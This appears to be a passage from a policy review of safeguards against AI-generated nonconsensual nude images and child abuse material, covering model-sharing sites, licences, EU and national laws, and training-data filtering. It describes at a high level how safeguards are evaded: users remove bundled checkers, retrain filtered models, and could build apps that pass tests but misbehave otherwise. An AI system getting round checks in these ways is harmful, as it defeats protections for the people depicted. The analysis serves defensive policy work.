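Sceptics argue that once one capable model is freely available, safeguards on other models achieve nothing. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it, partly by comparison with online piracy. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find copies. They add that many people who make fake nudes are minors, whom a small obstacle may deter.

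The comparison with piracy supports the general idea that friction changes behaviour, but people can buy a legal substitute for pirated material, and there is none for fake nudes of a particular person. One skilled person can also remove the friction for everybody else by sharing a model, since a newcomer then only has to find it. Cui and colleagues collected links to 4,216 models that forum members had shared, of which 1,451 were explicitly described as sexual.

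Model-sharing sites can make that harder. Civitai, where people publish customised image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from new regulations and payment companies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) notes that the site already prohibited explicit images of identifiable people, so the researchers had to infer what a model was for from warning signs in its description. After the ban, users archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Cui and colleagues found that almost all the sexual models in their sample were on a single archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models there at least once, but people could still download them.

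An output checker can't screen images that people generate after downloading a model, but a sharing site could use one to test models before publishing them. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing nonconsensual intimate images. A site that ran a fixed set of test requests through every new app would need a reliable classifier to judge the results. The classifier would have to work across many models and picture styles, and an uploader who knew the test might build an app that produced acceptable images only during testing.

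### Licences

A model's licence could require anyone who serves its pictures to others to run a filter. Such a term can bind an identifiable company with customers, but it has little effect on an anonymous person with a downloaded copy. Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms effectively unenforceable for open-weight models. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier, and people still turned it into a tool for making fake nudes.

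The licences and technical reports of newer models show little sign of stronger conditions. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed ten popular families of open-weight video models. The table shows how many developers mentioned each safeguard, even if only in one sentence.

| Safeguard | Developers who mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 |
| Further training to remove a capability or resist tampering | 1 |
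| Testing for sexual content | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Nonconsensual intimate images, in the licence | 5 |

The team asked all ten developers for more information and got one brief reply. Some developers may have done more than they published, and the team read only English documents. The review covers video models, not image generators, whose developers may behave differently. Still, a company building an app on one of these models would often learn almost nothing about which safeguards it had to add.

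### Laws on undressing apps and intimate deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate content made without consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not place systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) summarises a WIRED report that lists content classification, training the model to refuse and detecting abuse among the expected measures. The maximum penalty is €35 million.

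This gives output checkers a legal role they cannot fully perform, because they can recognise nudity but cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. The undressing sites in Mantzarlis's audit handled consent by asking users to tick a box. For real protection, an operator would have to verify consent separately or block every sexual edit of a realistic photograph. Blocking them all would also stop adults from making such edits to pictures of themselves.

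Enforcement has barely started. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten largest undressing sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy, though that is too early to judge the law. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted and Ignored* that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it online. They want the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too, and they want hosts, payment companies and app stores to have duties of their own.

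Other laws act at different points:

- Arkansas passed a law in April 2025 that lets its attorney general sue a provider or developer whose image technology someone used for deepfakes, if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". A court might have to decide whether a checker that users can delete is one.
- In the United States and the United Kingdom, platforms have to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours. This law acts on the published picture, so it applies whichever model made it.
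- The United Kingdom already bans AI-generated child sexual abuse images however people make them. When the Internet Watch Foundation published its 2026 report, Parliament was also considering an offence of making, possessing or supplying a model designed to produce them.

Authorities can enforce these laws against a person with a private machine, but only after somebody discovers what that person did. Medeiros and colleagues found that many forum members knew about the regulations and were unconcerned. The duty to run a checker is most likely to work on businesses that depend on app stores, advertising and payment companies, because they have much more to lose.

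### Filtering the training data

Because users can easily remove a checker, a developer might prefer a safeguard inside the model's parameters. Filtering the training data removes unwanted pictures, so the generator never learns to make them. Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that this was likely to be much more effective than any output filter.

Stable Diffusion offers a natural comparison. Stability AI trained version 2.0 on data from which it had removed adult material with LAION's detector. Kamachee and colleagues then counted sexual content on Civitai for both generations of the model:

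| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x |
|---|---|---|
| Search results for sexual images | More than 179,345 | 128 |
| Customised models for sexual content | 37,075 | 186 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Version 2 was unpopular for every purpose, so the first two rows exaggerate the effect of filtering. The last two rows imply about 75,700 non-sexual models for version 1 and 930 for version 2, a gap of roughly 80 to one. After adjusting for that gap, sexual models were about two and a half times rarer for version 2. The true effect may be larger, since some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it could not produce sexual content. They also complained that it handled celebrities and artists poorly, so other changes to the model may have mattered.

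Wan is a counterexample. Alibaba reported scoring Wan's training data for sexual content and removing what was inappropriate, yet Wan became the main source of videos on the 4chan board. Alibaba published no details of the filter, so it is unclear whether the filter missed too much or people later trained the model to produce sexual content.

A controlled experiment can better separate those explanations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) examined a proposal to remove all pictures of children from training data so that a model could not combine children with sexual content. For ethical and legal reasons, they measured how hard it was to generate a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses.

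They define difficulty as the time an attacker needs. Let $Q_\alpha$ be the number of independent attempts needed to succeed at least once with probability $\alpha$. If changing the model takes time $t_1$ and each attempt takes time $t_2$, a safeguard is adequate when

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

where the developer chooses $t_{\max}$, for example 20 years. On a hosted service, users usually cannot change the model, so $t_1$ is zero and the safeguard has to make $Q_\alpha$ very large. With an open-weight model, the attacker can spend some time on further training and then need only a few attempts.

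The team tested more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures and captions, and the best found 94%. The 6% it missed would amount to millions in a dataset of billions of pictures. The team then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. An attacker needed at most 12 prompts to get the stand-in from a filtered model with high probability. If that means 95%, at least 22% of attempts succeeded. Koltermann (2026) puts the added effort at up to about 10 prompts in CISPA's own summary, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.

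Filtering made the children in generated images look at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. But after further training on ordinary pictures of children, filtered models needed about as many prompts as unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to two years. Further training could restore the concept even when the filter had missed nothing. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

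Filtering the training data also had side effects. Models trained without images of children had trouble drawing playgrounds, and when prompted for a "mother" they produced noticeably older women. An operator can reduce an output checker's false alarms by moving a threshold, but these side effects are built into the model by the time training ends.

The experiment used much smaller datasets than commercial developers do, and its stand-in for the forbidden material may be easier or harder to generate than the material itself. It also measured what one determined person can do, while the Civitai counts reflect what many people chose to do. Filtering can discourage casual users, who won't train a model themselves, without stopping someone who will. It is harder to undo than a bundled checker because somebody has to train the missing ability back in instead of just leaving out a component, but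 this advantage ends once somebody shares the retrained model.

Better checkers would help developers filter training data, because developers use the same kind of classifier to find the pictures they remove. A detector that missed fewer painted or crowded scenes would leave fewer of them in the data. Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, which is called unlearning. Kamachee and colleagues describe most unlearning methods as brittle, although one withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual content. Such resistance raises $t_1$ in the formula by Creţu and colleagues, the quantity an open-weight developer needs to increase.

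### What a stronger checker changes in each deployment

| Deployment | Who can leave the checker out | What a stronger checker changes | Who else can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Only the operator | It stops more deliberate evasion as well as casual and accidental misuse | The operator, by closing accounts; regulators |
| Third-party app | The app's operator, but not its users | It helps if the operator wants to block abuse, and does nothing on a site that sells undressing | App stores, payment companies, regulators, the model's licensor |
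| Model-sharing site | Anyone who downloads a model | It can screen example pictures and apps that run on the site, and help test new models, but cannot follow a download | The site, by refusing or removing models |
| Private machine | The user | It reduces unwanted pictures for people who keep it, and does nothing against anyone who removes it | Developers, by filtering training data before release; police, after discovery |
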